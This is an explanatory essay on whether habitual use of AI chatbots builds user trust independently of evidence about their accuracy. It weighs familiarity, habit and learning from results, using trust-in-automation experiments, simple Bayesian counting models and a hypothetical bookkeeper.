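# Does habitual use of AI assistants build trust before any judgment of reliability?

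## What the question asks and how trust is measured

Trust in automation is a field of psychology and engineering that studies how willing people are to depend on machines that act or decide for them. Experiments began in earnest around 1990 with simulated industrial plants, and the field now also covers autopilots, driver assistance and AI assistants such as ChatGPT. One of its older questions is why people who use a system a lot often trust it more. It is hard to tell whether they trust it because it has been right or simply because they have used it so much.

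A bookkeeper might start using a chatbot for small tasks at work. Over eight months she asks it about 600 questions on tax rules, spreadsheet formulas and the wording of letters to late payers. She checks perhaps 20 of the answers against a source outside the chat, mostly the ones that look odd to her. In the first week she read every answer twice, but now she just pastes them in.

She is invented, but using a chatbot as often as she does is not unusual. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about a quarter use chatbots daily and 12% several times a day. Her light checking is not unusual either. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 35.5% said they rarely or never check a chatbot's answers, although about nine in ten accepted that checking was fully or mostly their own job. These are a vendor's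 figures, so they call for some caution. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* draws on interviews with 129 people from the company's courses on using AI, most of them daily users. The barrier to checking they named most often was not knowing the subject well enough, so light checking need not come from laziness. Someone who asks about a tax rule because she does not know it will struggle to judge the answer.

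Her trust might be based on the 20 checks, it might have grown as she asked the 600 questions, or she might already have had it on the first day.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition much of the field has adopted, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. A user who checks every answer or has nothing at stake doesn't need trust. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or letting it act, whatever the person says she feels. Reliability is how often the system is right, or does the task properly, in given conditions, so the same chatbot can be reliable for wording letters but poor on tax.

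Calibrated trust matches a system's reliability and changes when that reliability changes. A user who is always 80% confident looks calibrated if the system happens to be right 80% of the time, but only until the system changes. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases where a large change in a system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Overreliance is a failure of behaviour in which a person accepts output she should have rejected or checked.

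Initial trust is the trust a person has in a product before first using it, based on her general disposition, the product's reputation or experience with similar systems. A habit is a learned link between a situation and an action, strong enough that the situation triggers the action without deliberation. A bookkeeper acts out of habit if she meets an unfamiliar tax term and opens the chat window before thinking about it. If she then uses the answer, she has relied on the chatbot, though trust may not have influenced what she did.

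Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied on AI without trusting it. They complained that "It's terrible at math" but still turned to it because at two in the morning they had nobody else to ask. They consulted human experts less often, though they trusted them more. People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See describe people who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but lack the time or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe people who report trusting an AI system but avoid it because new technology makes them anxious or the risk looks high, as well as people who call an AI untrustworthy but follow its advice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the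 correlations between trust and reliance across people and found them quite low on average.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, in a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. A judgment of reliability is a belief, so in this sequence it comes before trust. But Lee and See also allow trust to form by feeling or by analogy, as when a tool resembles one that has served the user well. Neither requires a count of right and wrong answers, so trust could form before any judgment of reliability.

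### Three meanings of "before"

"Before" can mean at first use. This version is the easiest to test, because a researcher can ask for a trust rating before the first answer appears or watch whether people accept the first piece of advice. A positive result would show that initial trust exists, but not that habitual use builds trust. It would also make that second claim harder to prove. If the bookkeeper trusted the chatbot as much on the first day as at question 600, the questions in between did not increase her trust, but a researcher who met her only at the end could easily conclude that they had.

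"Before" can also refer to a period of use in which trust grows without any evidence of accuracy. Showing this would require people who never learn whether the answers were right and cannot work it out for themselves. They would have to trust the system more after 200 uses than after 20, and by about the same margin whether or not it had been accurate. It is hard to keep people from judging accuracy for themselves, because those without feedback look for substitutes. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who got no feedback rated advisers by how often the advice agreed with their own view, which is still a judgment of reliability, though one made on poor grounds.

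On the strongest reading, people trust the system more after seeing it make errors. A researcher could mistake two weaker results for this one. In the first, trust falls, but more slowly than the system's record warrants, which shows slow learning rather than growing trust. In the second, trust rises because the system makes fewer errors than the user expected. A user who expected one wrong answer in three and sees one in ten should trust the system more. A study of the strongest reading therefore has to ask users beforehand what error rate they expect, then test whether their trust rises when the actual rate is higher.

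### Why exposure and evidence arrive together

Each question a person asks an assistant adds one exposure and may also show her how well it performs. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, a person who has used it *n* times has received *np* right answers on average, so with *p* fixed, more use also means more right answers on average. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) includes a finding that people trusted a system more the more they used it. Repeated exposure and good performance explain this finding equally well.

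If a user's trust rises with use while the assistant's success rate stays constant, that doesn't show that habit built the trust, because the user may only be learning from results. Suppose she starts undecided, as though she had already seen one right answer and one wrong one, and then counts. After *n* answers, *k* of them right, her estimate of reliability is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the assistant is right nine times in ten, her estimate rises from 50% to 83% (10/12) after 10 answers and 89% (91/102) after 100. The same pattern will appear for any user who learns this way and starts with an estimate below the assistant's actual success rate.

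The bookkeeper's history separates the two quantities slightly, since she has 600 exposures and only 20 checks. But she checked the answers that looked odd, so her count leaves out mistakes that looked plausible. Some unchecked answers also produced evidence later, when a formula worked or the tax office queried a return. An outsider could not tell how much evidence she had received, even from her whole chat log.

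To separate the effect of exposure from that of performance, an experimenter has to set three things independently: the number of uses, the system's accuracy, and the ground-truth feedback, which is outside information, given after a decision, on whether the system was right. The smallest version randomly assigns each participant to 20 or 200 uses, to a system that is right 60% or 90% of the time, and to feedback after every answer or no feedback, which makes eight groups. Participants rate their trust before the first use. At the end, they all work through the same test questions, including some seeded errors, which are known mistakes that the experimenter places among real outputs to see who catches them.

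If exposure builds trust, people with 200 uses should trust the system more than those with 20, at both levels of accuracy and with or without feedback. If trust depends on performance, extra uses should matter mainly where there is feedback, moving trust towards 90% for the better system and towards 60% for the worse one. Both effects could be present, in which case the design would measure the size of each. Random assignment also avoids a problem with ordinary use, where people who already trust a system use it more and people who have been disappointed by it stop using it.

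Published experiments partly address this question. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had a chatbot argue for the right answer always, half the time or never, and told only some participants the correct answer after each conversation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, controlled how reliable a picture-recognition aid was. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, separated what people first hear about a system from what they then experience by pairing five introductions with five sets of skin-lesion cases. They measured calibration as the gap between each person's trust judgments and the system's performance on the cases that person saw.

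| Experiment | Uses per person | Accuracy | Feedback on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 5 conversations | 100%, 50% or 0% over the first four | After each conversation, or none |
| Yang and colleagues | 40 trials | 70%, 80% or 90% | After every trial |
| Ventura and colleagues | 15 cases | Varies between five sets of cases | General figure at the start, none per case |
| The separating design | 20 or 200, by chance | 60% or 90% | After every answer, or none |

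None of the three experiments varies the number of uses between participants, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Participants who get no feedback do use the AI repeatedly without having its results confirmed, but only for five conversations or fifteen cases, which is far too few to count as habitual use.

### Ratings and behaviour

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists thirty ways to measure trust. The most common is to ask people how much they trust the system, often with a single question written for the study. There are also longer questionnaires and tested short ones. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item scale whose scores change when researchers alter a system's trustworthiness and predict whether people intend to rely on it. Most studies take one rating at the end, but Yang and colleagues tracked changes in trust by having participants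 mark a line from no trust to complete trust after every trial.

The wording of scale items matters more than usual here because the question is about trust that comes before a judgment of reliability. One widely used scale, as Everett and colleagues point out, includes the statement "The system is reliable". Anyone who agrees with it has already judged reliability, so a high total score cannot be evidence that trust came first. Another scale in the catalogue has five subscales, one of which is called Familiarity. If a researcher averages all 19 items, a user's score could rise merely because she has encountered the system more often, which would look like an effect of exposure on trust. Researchers can avoid this by analysing the trust items separately, and several have.

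Measuring trust through behaviour takes a more elaborate procedure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, the person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then may revise. Researchers use these responses to compute an agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice, and a switch fraction, the share of decisions that the person changes after seeing it. Neither shows whether the person was right to follow the advice. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 two-option questions. One user rejects its 20 wrong answers and accepts the rest. Another accepts all 20 wrong answers and rejects 20 of the right ones. Both agree with it 80% of the time, but the first gets 100 questions right and the second gets 60. Some researchers therefore also count how often people accept wrong advice, how often they switch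 from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

The routine makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. This lets a researcher observe whether they switch, but it also interrupts the automatic acceptance that a researcher interested in habit may want to study. Ventura and colleagues note from earlier work that committing first reduces overreliance. The bookkeeper never does this, because she asks when she has no answer.

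Outside such tasks, researchers measure how often people check an output, how often they override a system acting on its own, and how much work they hand over to it. These records can miss some of the checking people do. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) searched 9,830 conversations for signs of evaluation, such as fact-checking or questioning the model's reasoning. The chats don't show whether a user ran the code elsewhere, showed a draft to a colleague, or compared an answer with what she already knew.

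Ratings and behaviour can therefore disagree even when the researcher has measured both well. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists people's imperfect memory of their own conduct as a weakness of questionnaires. People also weigh trust in the system against confidence in themselves, so two users with the same trust may act differently because one of them knows the subject. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that one person may follow advice because she thinks well of the system, while another follows it despite thinking poorly of it. The mismatch is common enough to have a name, the "trust reliance paradox", which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* traces to an experiment with a conversational bot. One remedy is to collect several measures side by side, as in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where participants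 flagged errors in a chain of reasoning, said whether they agreed with its verdict and rated their trust. If a researcher records only that the bookkeeper checks less than she did in the first week, it is hard to tell whether she trusts the chatbot more, is bored by checking, or has learned which answers need it.

Researchers have studied regular use with laboratory experiments, records of people supervising deployed systems such as partly automated cars and coding agents, studies that follow the same users over months, and one-off surveys that compare heavy users with light ones. The experiments are usually the only studies that control how accurate the system is, but use generally lasts long enough to become habitual only outside the laboratory.

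## Three explanations: familiarity, habit and learning from results

Psychologists have at least three explanations for why trust might grow with use. People may come to like a system because it is familiar. They may fall into a habit of using it, which looks much like trust to an observer. Or they may learn from its results how often it is right. All three could apply to the bookkeeper, but they lead to different predictions about what happens if she gets no feedback, changes jobs, or keeps using a chatbot that has become less accurate.

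### Familiarity and liking

The mere-exposure effect is a rise in liking that comes from repeated contact alone. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed 72 people made-up seven-letter words for about two seconds each and had them say each word aloud. Some words appeared once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then told people that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad the meaning of each was, including two words they had not seen before. Different people saw different words most often, so the result could not come just from some words sounding more pleasant. Each of the twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen it more often.

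Saying the words aloud might have contributed to the effect, because words get easier to pronounce with practice. So Zajonc repeated the experiment with characters that resembled Chinese, which people only looked at, and found the same effect for eleven of the twelve characters. In a third experiment, students looked at yearbook photographs of men and rated how much they might like each man. Ratings rose with exposure for nine of the twelve faces.

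The first few exposures had the largest effect. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 5 to 25 added about as much as going from 1 to 5. If trust in a chatbot followed the same curve, going from 200 questions to 600 would have added no more to the bookkeeper's trust than going from one to three. Another team found no effect when it showed people ordinary English words up to ten more times. Zajonc explained this by the same reasoning, since people had already met those words perhaps a thousand times.

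Liking can also fall again with enough exposure. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, combined 268 exposure curves from 81 articles and found that liking rose to a peak and then declined. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. Some experiments find no effect. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one in which younger and older adults saw 24 faces varying numbers of times and then rated how much they liked 48 faces. The researchers followed methods that had produced the effect before, but found substantial evidence that repetition made no difference.

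Researchers disagree about why exposure raises liking. Zajonc thought that people are wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades when they meet it again and nothing bad happens. To test this, he measured people's skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while they looked at the made-up words. The response to a word shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings. A word first shown late in the session still drew a strong response, so people had not simply got used to the procedure.

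Zajonc's explanation applies only while nothing bad happens, since he accepted that a harmful event would make people avoid the thing more. An assistant's mistakes can do harm, as when a client has to pay a tax penalty, and a user who suffers from them has experienced more than mere exposure. The explanation also overlaps with learning from results, because the person learns that the thing is harmless. But learning that a chatbot is harmless to talk to doesn't establish that its tax advice is correct.

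A rival explanation is fluency, the ease with which people take in what they see or read. Familiar things are easier to take in, which feels pleasant, and people attribute the pleasant feeling to the thing itself. Simply Psychology describes a 1980 experiment in which Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes for about a millisecond each. People could not tell afterwards which shapes they had seen, but when they had to say which of two shapes they preferred, about 60% of their choices were the shape they had seen. Some fluency theorists think that not remembering strengthens the effect, since people who remember a shape can attribute the ease to having seen it before. Daily users know they have used the chatbot before, so on this view the effect should be weak for them. The point is unsettled, because more recent experiments have found smaller effects, or none, when people were unaware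 of the exposure.

Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* that people like frequently shown items partly because those items stand out from the others. They compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for those characters was 0.77 when other characters in the series appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and about zero when others appeared 243 times. Because these figures come from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven also ran one that separately varied how many times an item appeared and how often it appeared relative to other items. Liking depended on the relative frequency, and the absolute number of appearances had no significant effect. If the same holds for chatbots, a person who uses one every day and another once a month should come to prefer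 the first, but someone who uses both every day should not come to like either much better through exposure.

### From liking to belief and trust

Repetition also makes people rate statements as truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) describe the 1977 study that first reported it, in which Hasher and colleagues had people judge plausible statements in three sessions. Some were true (lithium is the lightest metal) and some false (the capybara is the largest marsupial). Ratings of the repeated statements rose from one session to the next, as much for false statements as for true ones. Hassan and Barber also showed people trivia up to 27 times and asked for truth ratings a week later. The ratings rose logarithmically with repetition, as liking had in Zajonc's work, and the second encounter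 made the largest difference.

Repeating a statement has a small but dependable effect on how believable it seems. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated that repetition increased belief by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. But the effect dropped to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when people had judged the truth of each statement on first seeing it. When people got some sign that a particular statement was false, repetition made it less believable on average. This reversal was strongest in studies that gave corrective feedback after a delay, though there were only seven estimates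 of that kind.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in two experiments on product claims, reported in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. In one experiment, 527 people only read the claims, and later rated them as truer than new ones. A red label saying "Advertising" did not significantly reduce the ratings. In the other, people judged whether each claim was true when they first read it, and later rated the repeated claims as no truer than new ones.

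If a chatbot gives the bookkeeper the same wrong tax threshold in March, May and July, she may well believe it by July, particularly if she never asked whether it was right. The illusory truth effect can explain this because the statement was repeated. But most of the chatbot's answers are new to her, and the effect cannot explain why she would believe a new statement from the same source.

Fluency is the usual explanation here too, and feelings may play a part. Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, recorded people's facial muscle activity and found that repeated statements drew emotional reactions, which predicted whether people judged the statements true. *Illusory implications* describes an alternative theory in which people believe any idea as soon as they take it in and need a further step to reject it. On that theory, a user could believe an answer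 the first time she reads it.

None of this shows that familiarity makes people trust a source's competence. Silva, Chrobot and colleagues (2017) came closer in *Make It Short and Easy*. They asked 58 people to rate how trustworthy 30 eBay sellers looked, from 1 to 10, and then to rate all 30 again. Sellers with easy names such as Sibu averaged 5.18, and those with names such as Vlegtiqclapl averaged 3.97. Fluency therefore affected trust, even though people could also see each seller's star rating. Seeing the sellers a second time had no significant effect on trust, although the researchers had predicted an increase.

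One repetition is a weak test, and every seller appeared twice, so none became more familiar than the others. That may matter, because *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites work in which the illusory truth effect appeared reliably only when people judged fluent and less fluent items together. In a later experiment, Silva and colleagues varied how easy the product descriptions were to read, and this also affected trust in the sellers. A chatbot that writes clearly might gain some trust in the same way, but from its first answer, so clear writing could explain high initial trust more easily than trust that grows over months.

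Liking may instead change what people do without changing how competent they think the system is. In a 2011 experiment by Merritt, only liking for an automated aid significantly predicted reliance early in the task, while trust predicted it later. How accurate people thought the aid was had no significant direct effect at any stage. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people screened X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Among those who took any advice, people who liked the aid better than the person relied on it increasingly during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trust predicted which adviser they followed.

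Both experiments suggest that liking matters most at the start, before people have seen many results, but neither shows that repeated exposure caused the liking. For the familiarity explanation, there is therefore good evidence that exposure can raise liking and some evidence that liking can raise reliance, but little evidence that exposure raises trust in competence.

### Habit

A habit forms when a person repeats an action in a stable situation. At first, when the bookkeeper doesn't know a rule, she thinks about where to look it up and chooses the chatbot. If she keeps doing this at the same desk with the same kind of work, and the result is usually good enough, the choice gradually becomes a habit. Good results help link the situation to the action, but once the link is strong, the action depends much less on what she currently thinks of the results.

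Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues measured how quickly this happens in *How are habits formed* (2010). They asked 96 volunteers to pick a simple action, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast, and to do it every day in the same situation for 12 weeks. The volunteers reported each day whether they had done it and how automatic it felt. Automaticity rose quickly at first and then flattened out towards a ceiling, which the researchers described with the curve

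*automaticity after t days = A − B*e^(−*ct*)

where *A* is the ceiling, *B* is how far below it the person starts, and *c* sets the speed. The median time to reach 95% of the ceiling was 66 days, and individual estimates ran from 18 to 254 days. Estimates beyond 84 days are extrapolations, since the study ended then. The curve also suited some people better than others: the researchers could fit it for 62 of them and got a good fit for 39. A person who starts from zero and needs 66 days to get to 95% is already half way to the ceiling after about 15 days.

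This curve looks much like the one for liking. It also looks like the reliability estimate of a user who counts right and wrong answers, because that estimate climbs fast over the first ten answers and slowly after that. A researcher who sees trust or use rise and level off cannot tell from the shape alone which process caused it. The length of the study is better evidence. For example, the experiment by Yang and colleagues took about half an hour, which is long enough for learning but probably too short for a habit to form.

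Researchers usually measure habit by asking people about it. The Self-Report Habit Index, which Verplanken and Orbell published in 2003, has twelve statements about a behaviour, including that the person does it frequently, does it automatically and would find it hard not to do it. A later four-item version by Gardner and colleagues keeps only the statements about automaticity, such as doing something without thinking or starting before realising it. The short version suits research on AI assistants better, because an item about frequency just measures exposure again. With either version, people report on something they do without much attention, so their answers may be inaccurate.

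Opening a chatbot and accepting its answer unchecked are also separate habits. The bookkeeper might open the chat window automatically but still read every answer carefully. To find out whether habit reduces checking, researchers have to ask about checking directly.

People can keep up a habit after they stop liking the result. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinemagoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Among people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema, those given stale popcorn ate about as much as those given fresh, though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less when the popcorn was stale. A daily user might likewise keep pasting in a chatbot's answers after her opinion of the chatbot has fallen. The comparison is limited because eating popcorn takes no thought, while an answer that makes no sense may break the routine.

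The habit explanation therefore predicts continued use and less checking, whether trust rises, stays the same or falls. Habit could still raise trust indirectly, because people sometimes infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, which psychologists call self-perception. If asked how much she trusts the chatbot, the bookkeeper may reason that she must trust it a good deal, since she hardly ever checks it. Her trust rating would then follow from her behaviour, the reverse of the sequence that Lee and See describe. Habit can also distort what users learn from results, because a user who checks less finds fewer mistakes.

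*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes an experiment that shows how hard it is to separate habit from trust. In it, 110 people imagined going on a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a day trip and a dull drive to another village to check on the feeding. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. Before the failures, trust rose quickly and people checked less and less often. Ullrich and colleagues treat the decision to use a robot as a sign of trust, but acknowledge that it may be "mindless", as when a driver gets used to a red warning light.

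All three explanations fit the falling number of checks. The robot had become familiar, leaving it alone had become routine, and it had fed the cat every day. Habit is perhaps the least likely explanation, since the four weeks were imaginary.

### Learning from results

If people learn from results, their trust should depend on what they have seen a system do. Lee and See trace the idea of calibration partly to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who adapted a theory of trust between romantic partners. In that theory, a person first judges whether a partner is predictable, then whether the partner is dependable, and finally comes to have faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. In a later experiment by Muir and Neville Moray, however, faith best predicted trust in a machine early on. People seem to start with some faith in a machine and learn afterwards how predictable it is.

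Lee and See say people can base trust on a system's performance, on how it works and on the purpose it was built for. The bookkeeper knows little about how a chatbot works, so she must rely mainly on its performance and its reputation. Her trust can also be more or less specific to the task. She might trust the chatbot with letters but not with tax, or she might have one level of trust for everything. In the second case, 300 good letters will make her more confident about tax rules she has never checked. Her trust on tax would then rise with use before she had any evidence about tax, even though she was learning from results.

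A 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload or mood, and learned trust comes from experience. Initial learned trust reflects what the person knows before first using a system, and dynamic learned trust changes as they use it. Only dynamic learned trust can respond to the system's actual results, though people's general attitudes may continue to affect it. *More Than a Feeling*, a 2021 paper on trust in robots, reviews earlier studies with conflicting results. One found lower dynamic learned trust in people with a negative attitude to robots, while another found no link between dynamic learned trust and implicit attitudes.

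Learning of this kind can be written as a formula. Yang and colleagues describe a model in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a rate. In its simplest form it extends the earlier count, which began with one right answer and one wrong one, to a user who starts with any *a* successes and *b* failures. Her estimate of the system's reliability is

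(*a* + successes) / (*a* + *b* + trials).

The starting estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the larger the sum *a* + *b*, the less new results change it. A user with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1 starts at 0.80, and so does one with *a* = 400 and *b* = 100. If each then sees 70 successes in 100 trials, the first user's estimate drops to 0.70 and the second's only to 0.78.

In a hypothetical example, a user starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 1 and asks an assistant 100 questions, and it answers 70 correctly. Her final estimate depends on which results she counts.

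| What the user counts | Right | Wrong | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result, with full feedback | 70 | 30 | 74/105 = 0.70 |
| Nine errors she notices, with all other answers as successes | 91 | 9 | 95/105 = 0.90 |
| Only 30 answers that she picks at random and checks | 21 | 9 | 25/35 = 0.71 |
| Only 12 odd-looking answers that she checks | 3 | 9 | 7/17 = 0.41 |

With full feedback, the user's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the assistant's actual success rate. The user who notices only nine of the 30 errors sees her trust rise to 0.90 with the same assistant. She is trying to learn, and she updates correctly on what she has counted, but she treats every error she misses as a success. More use would not correct her estimate, which would settle at 0.91 if she kept missing the same share of errors.

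In general, if the assistant is right with probability *p* and the user notices a share *d* of its errors, her estimate moves towards 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*. In the example, her trust would stay at 0.80 if she noticed 20 of the 30 errors, and would fall only if she noticed more. People who ask about subjects they don't know will often notice a smaller share. A user who learns from results can therefore come to trust an assistant more as she uses it, even when it is less reliable than she first expected.

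Thirty random checks give almost the same estimate as full feedback, for less than a third of the work. The estimate is less precise, because another random 30 might contain 19 or 23 right answers, which would give 0.66 or 0.77. The user who checks only odd-looking answers and ignores the rest gets an estimate of 0.41, which is far too low. The bookkeeper also checks the answers that look odd, but she probably gives the chatbot some credit for the unchecked answers she pastes in without trouble. Her estimate could be too high or too low, depending on how much credit she gives them.

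People do not weigh successes and failures equally. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, failures changed trust more. If the user in the example counts each failure twice, full feedback lowers her estimate to 74/135, or 0.55, well below the assistant's actual rate. But if she notices only nine errors and counts each of those twice, her estimate still rises, to 95/114, or 0.83, because the errors she misses don't lower it.

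Yang and colleagues also found that a correct recommendation raised trust more when people had got the answer wrong on their own. The bookkeeper asks about things she doesn't know, so every answer that seems to work is one she could not have given herself. Her trust may therefore grow faster than that of an expert using the same chatbot.

A simple count also reacts slowly to change. Suppose the same user sees 200 right answers in a row, which raises her estimate to 0.995, and the assistant's accuracy then drops to 50%. After 20 more answers, ten of them wrong, her estimate is still 0.95 if she notices every error and 0.98 if she notices only three. A user who noticed every error but remembered only the last 20 results would be at 0.56. To stay calibrated when a system's reliability changes, people have to give recent results more weight than old ones, though this makes their estimates less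 steady when reliability is constant.

### Where the predictions differ

The best way to separate familiarity from learning from results is to study people who use an assistant without being told whether its answers are right. Familiarity predicts that their trust will rise anyway, but so does learning if they count every unchallenged answer as a success. Testing for habit requires measuring users' trust and how often they check answers separately over the same period. If they checked less while their trust stayed the same, that would suggest habit, although boredom or a lack of time could have the same effect.

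When a system is consistently wrong and users find out each time, all three explanations imply that trust should decline, though familiarity might slow the decline. Simply Psychology describes an experiment in which people repeatedly saw photographs of men labelled "criminal". When the researchers backed up the label, for instance with a picture of the crime, people liked the men less with each exposure, but without such reminders they liked them more. The review interprets this as exposure and bad associations having separate effects that add together. If habit is the explanation, people should keep using the system for a time even though they trust it less.

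A change of setting affects habit most directly, because it removes the situation that triggers the action. If the bookkeeper moves to a new office with the same chatbot, she may have to decide again whether to use it, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed. A new kind of task affects learning more, because her old results may be a poor guide to how well the chatbot will do it. A redesign that changed how the chatbot looks and sounds would reduce familiarity, even if its answers stayed the same.

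Under all three explanations, users should be slow to react when a system that has long been reliable suddenly becomes less so. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Such a delay could come from familiarity, habit or a long memory of good results, so it doesn't favor any one explanation. A better test is to tell users that the system has become unreliable. Someone who learns from results should immediately trust it less and check it more, whereas someone acting out of habit may trust it less but keep accepting its answers.

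| Situation | Familiarity | Habit | Learning from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use without feedback | Liking rises early and then levels off or dips, whatever the accuracy; trust may follow | Use becomes automatic and checking falls; trust need not change | Trust stays near its starting level, or rises if users count unnoticed errors as successes |
| Consistent error with feedback | Trust falls, perhaps more slowly for a familiar system | Trust may fall, but use continues for a time | Trust falls towards the system's actual success rate |
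| Change of setting | Trust carries over if the system looks and sounds the same | Automatic use weakens; trust need not change | Trust carries over if users expect similar results, then follows the new ones |
| Sudden fall in reliability after a long good run | Trust stays high until errors cause trouble | Use continues with little checking, even after users hear of the fall | Trust falls once users notice errors, and faster if they give recent results more weight |

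## Laboratory experiments with automated aids

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied trust by having people work with simulated factories, cockpit instruments and luggage scanners. In most of these experiments, and in later ones with AI advice, the researchers set how often the aid would be wrong, so they could see whether people's trust followed its performance.

### Pumps, gauges and X-rays

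In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust after each run. The plant worked properly at first, and trust grew. Lee and Moray then made a pump faulty, so that it no longer pumped at the rate it was set to. The fault lasted for one run, then came back later and stayed.

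Trust fell as soon as the pump failed, and larger faults caused larger falls. Trust took several runs to recover after the brief fault, even though the plant was working again. Lee and Moray described this with an equation in which trust after a run depends on trust after the previous run, on how well the plant performed in both runs, and on the size of any fault in either. If half of any loss of trust carries over from one run to the next, a fault that lowers trust by 4 points leaves it 2 points below its earlier level one run later and 1 point below two runs later.

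The early growth in trust could have come from either exposure or good performance. The later fall is clearer evidence that performance matters, because trust dropped when the pump failed, even though the operators had more experience with the plant than ever. But trust alone did not determine which operators took over from the controllers. Lee and Moray suggested that people compare their trust in a controller with confidence in their own ability, and switch to manual control when their confidence is higher.

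Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied people's checking of an automated system rather than their trust in it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In a simulated flight task, people steered and managed fuel by hand while the system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They had to step in when the system missed one. For some people, the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

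After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for people whose system's reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, monitoring the system was people's only task, and they caught nearly all its failures whether or not its reliability changed.

Twenty minutes is too short for a habit to form, so something else must explain the drop in checking. People had three tasks and probably gave their attention to the two that needed constant work. Someone who missed a failure because she was busy steering may not have trusted the system at all.

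*Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (Merritt and Ilgen, 2008) followed the change from initial trust to trust based on experience. In the study, 255 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid, and answered the same six questions about trust at different times. Their early answers depended mainly on how inclined they were to trust machines in general, and their later answers depended more on the aid they had used, so the same questionnaire measured different things at different times.

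Students who worked with equally good aids still disagreed about the aids' quality. Their perceptions explained 52% of the variation in trust, on top of what the aids' actual characteristics explained. Part of that figure may arise because the same students rated both the aids' qualities and their own trust. But the finding fits the idea that people learn from the results they notice.

### Coming back to the same aid

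*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) had 201 people search for housing in three sessions on different days over a week. Each session had two searches, and in each search only one of 12 houses met all the requirements, such as a rent limit or a nearby supermarket. People could look through the houses themselves or ask an automated system for a suggestion, which they could open and check. In each session, the system was either right in both searches or wrong in both. The researchers used all eight possible sequences, from right in every session to wrong in every session.

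This design separates exposure from accuracy unusually well. In each session the system was right for four groups and wrong for the other four. If repeated use alone raised trust, average trust across all eight groups should have risen from one session to the next, but it did not change detectably. The order of right and wrong sessions explained 47% of the differences between people in average trust. Three sessions are few, but in Zajonc's experiments the first few exposures had the largest effect, so any sizeable familiarity effect should have started to show.

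In the group whose system was always wrong, trust fell slightly, though not significantly, and the share of people who asked the system for help fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. People in all groups were fairly good at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of those who opened a suggestion, 62% submitted it in sessions when the system was right and 15% when it was wrong.

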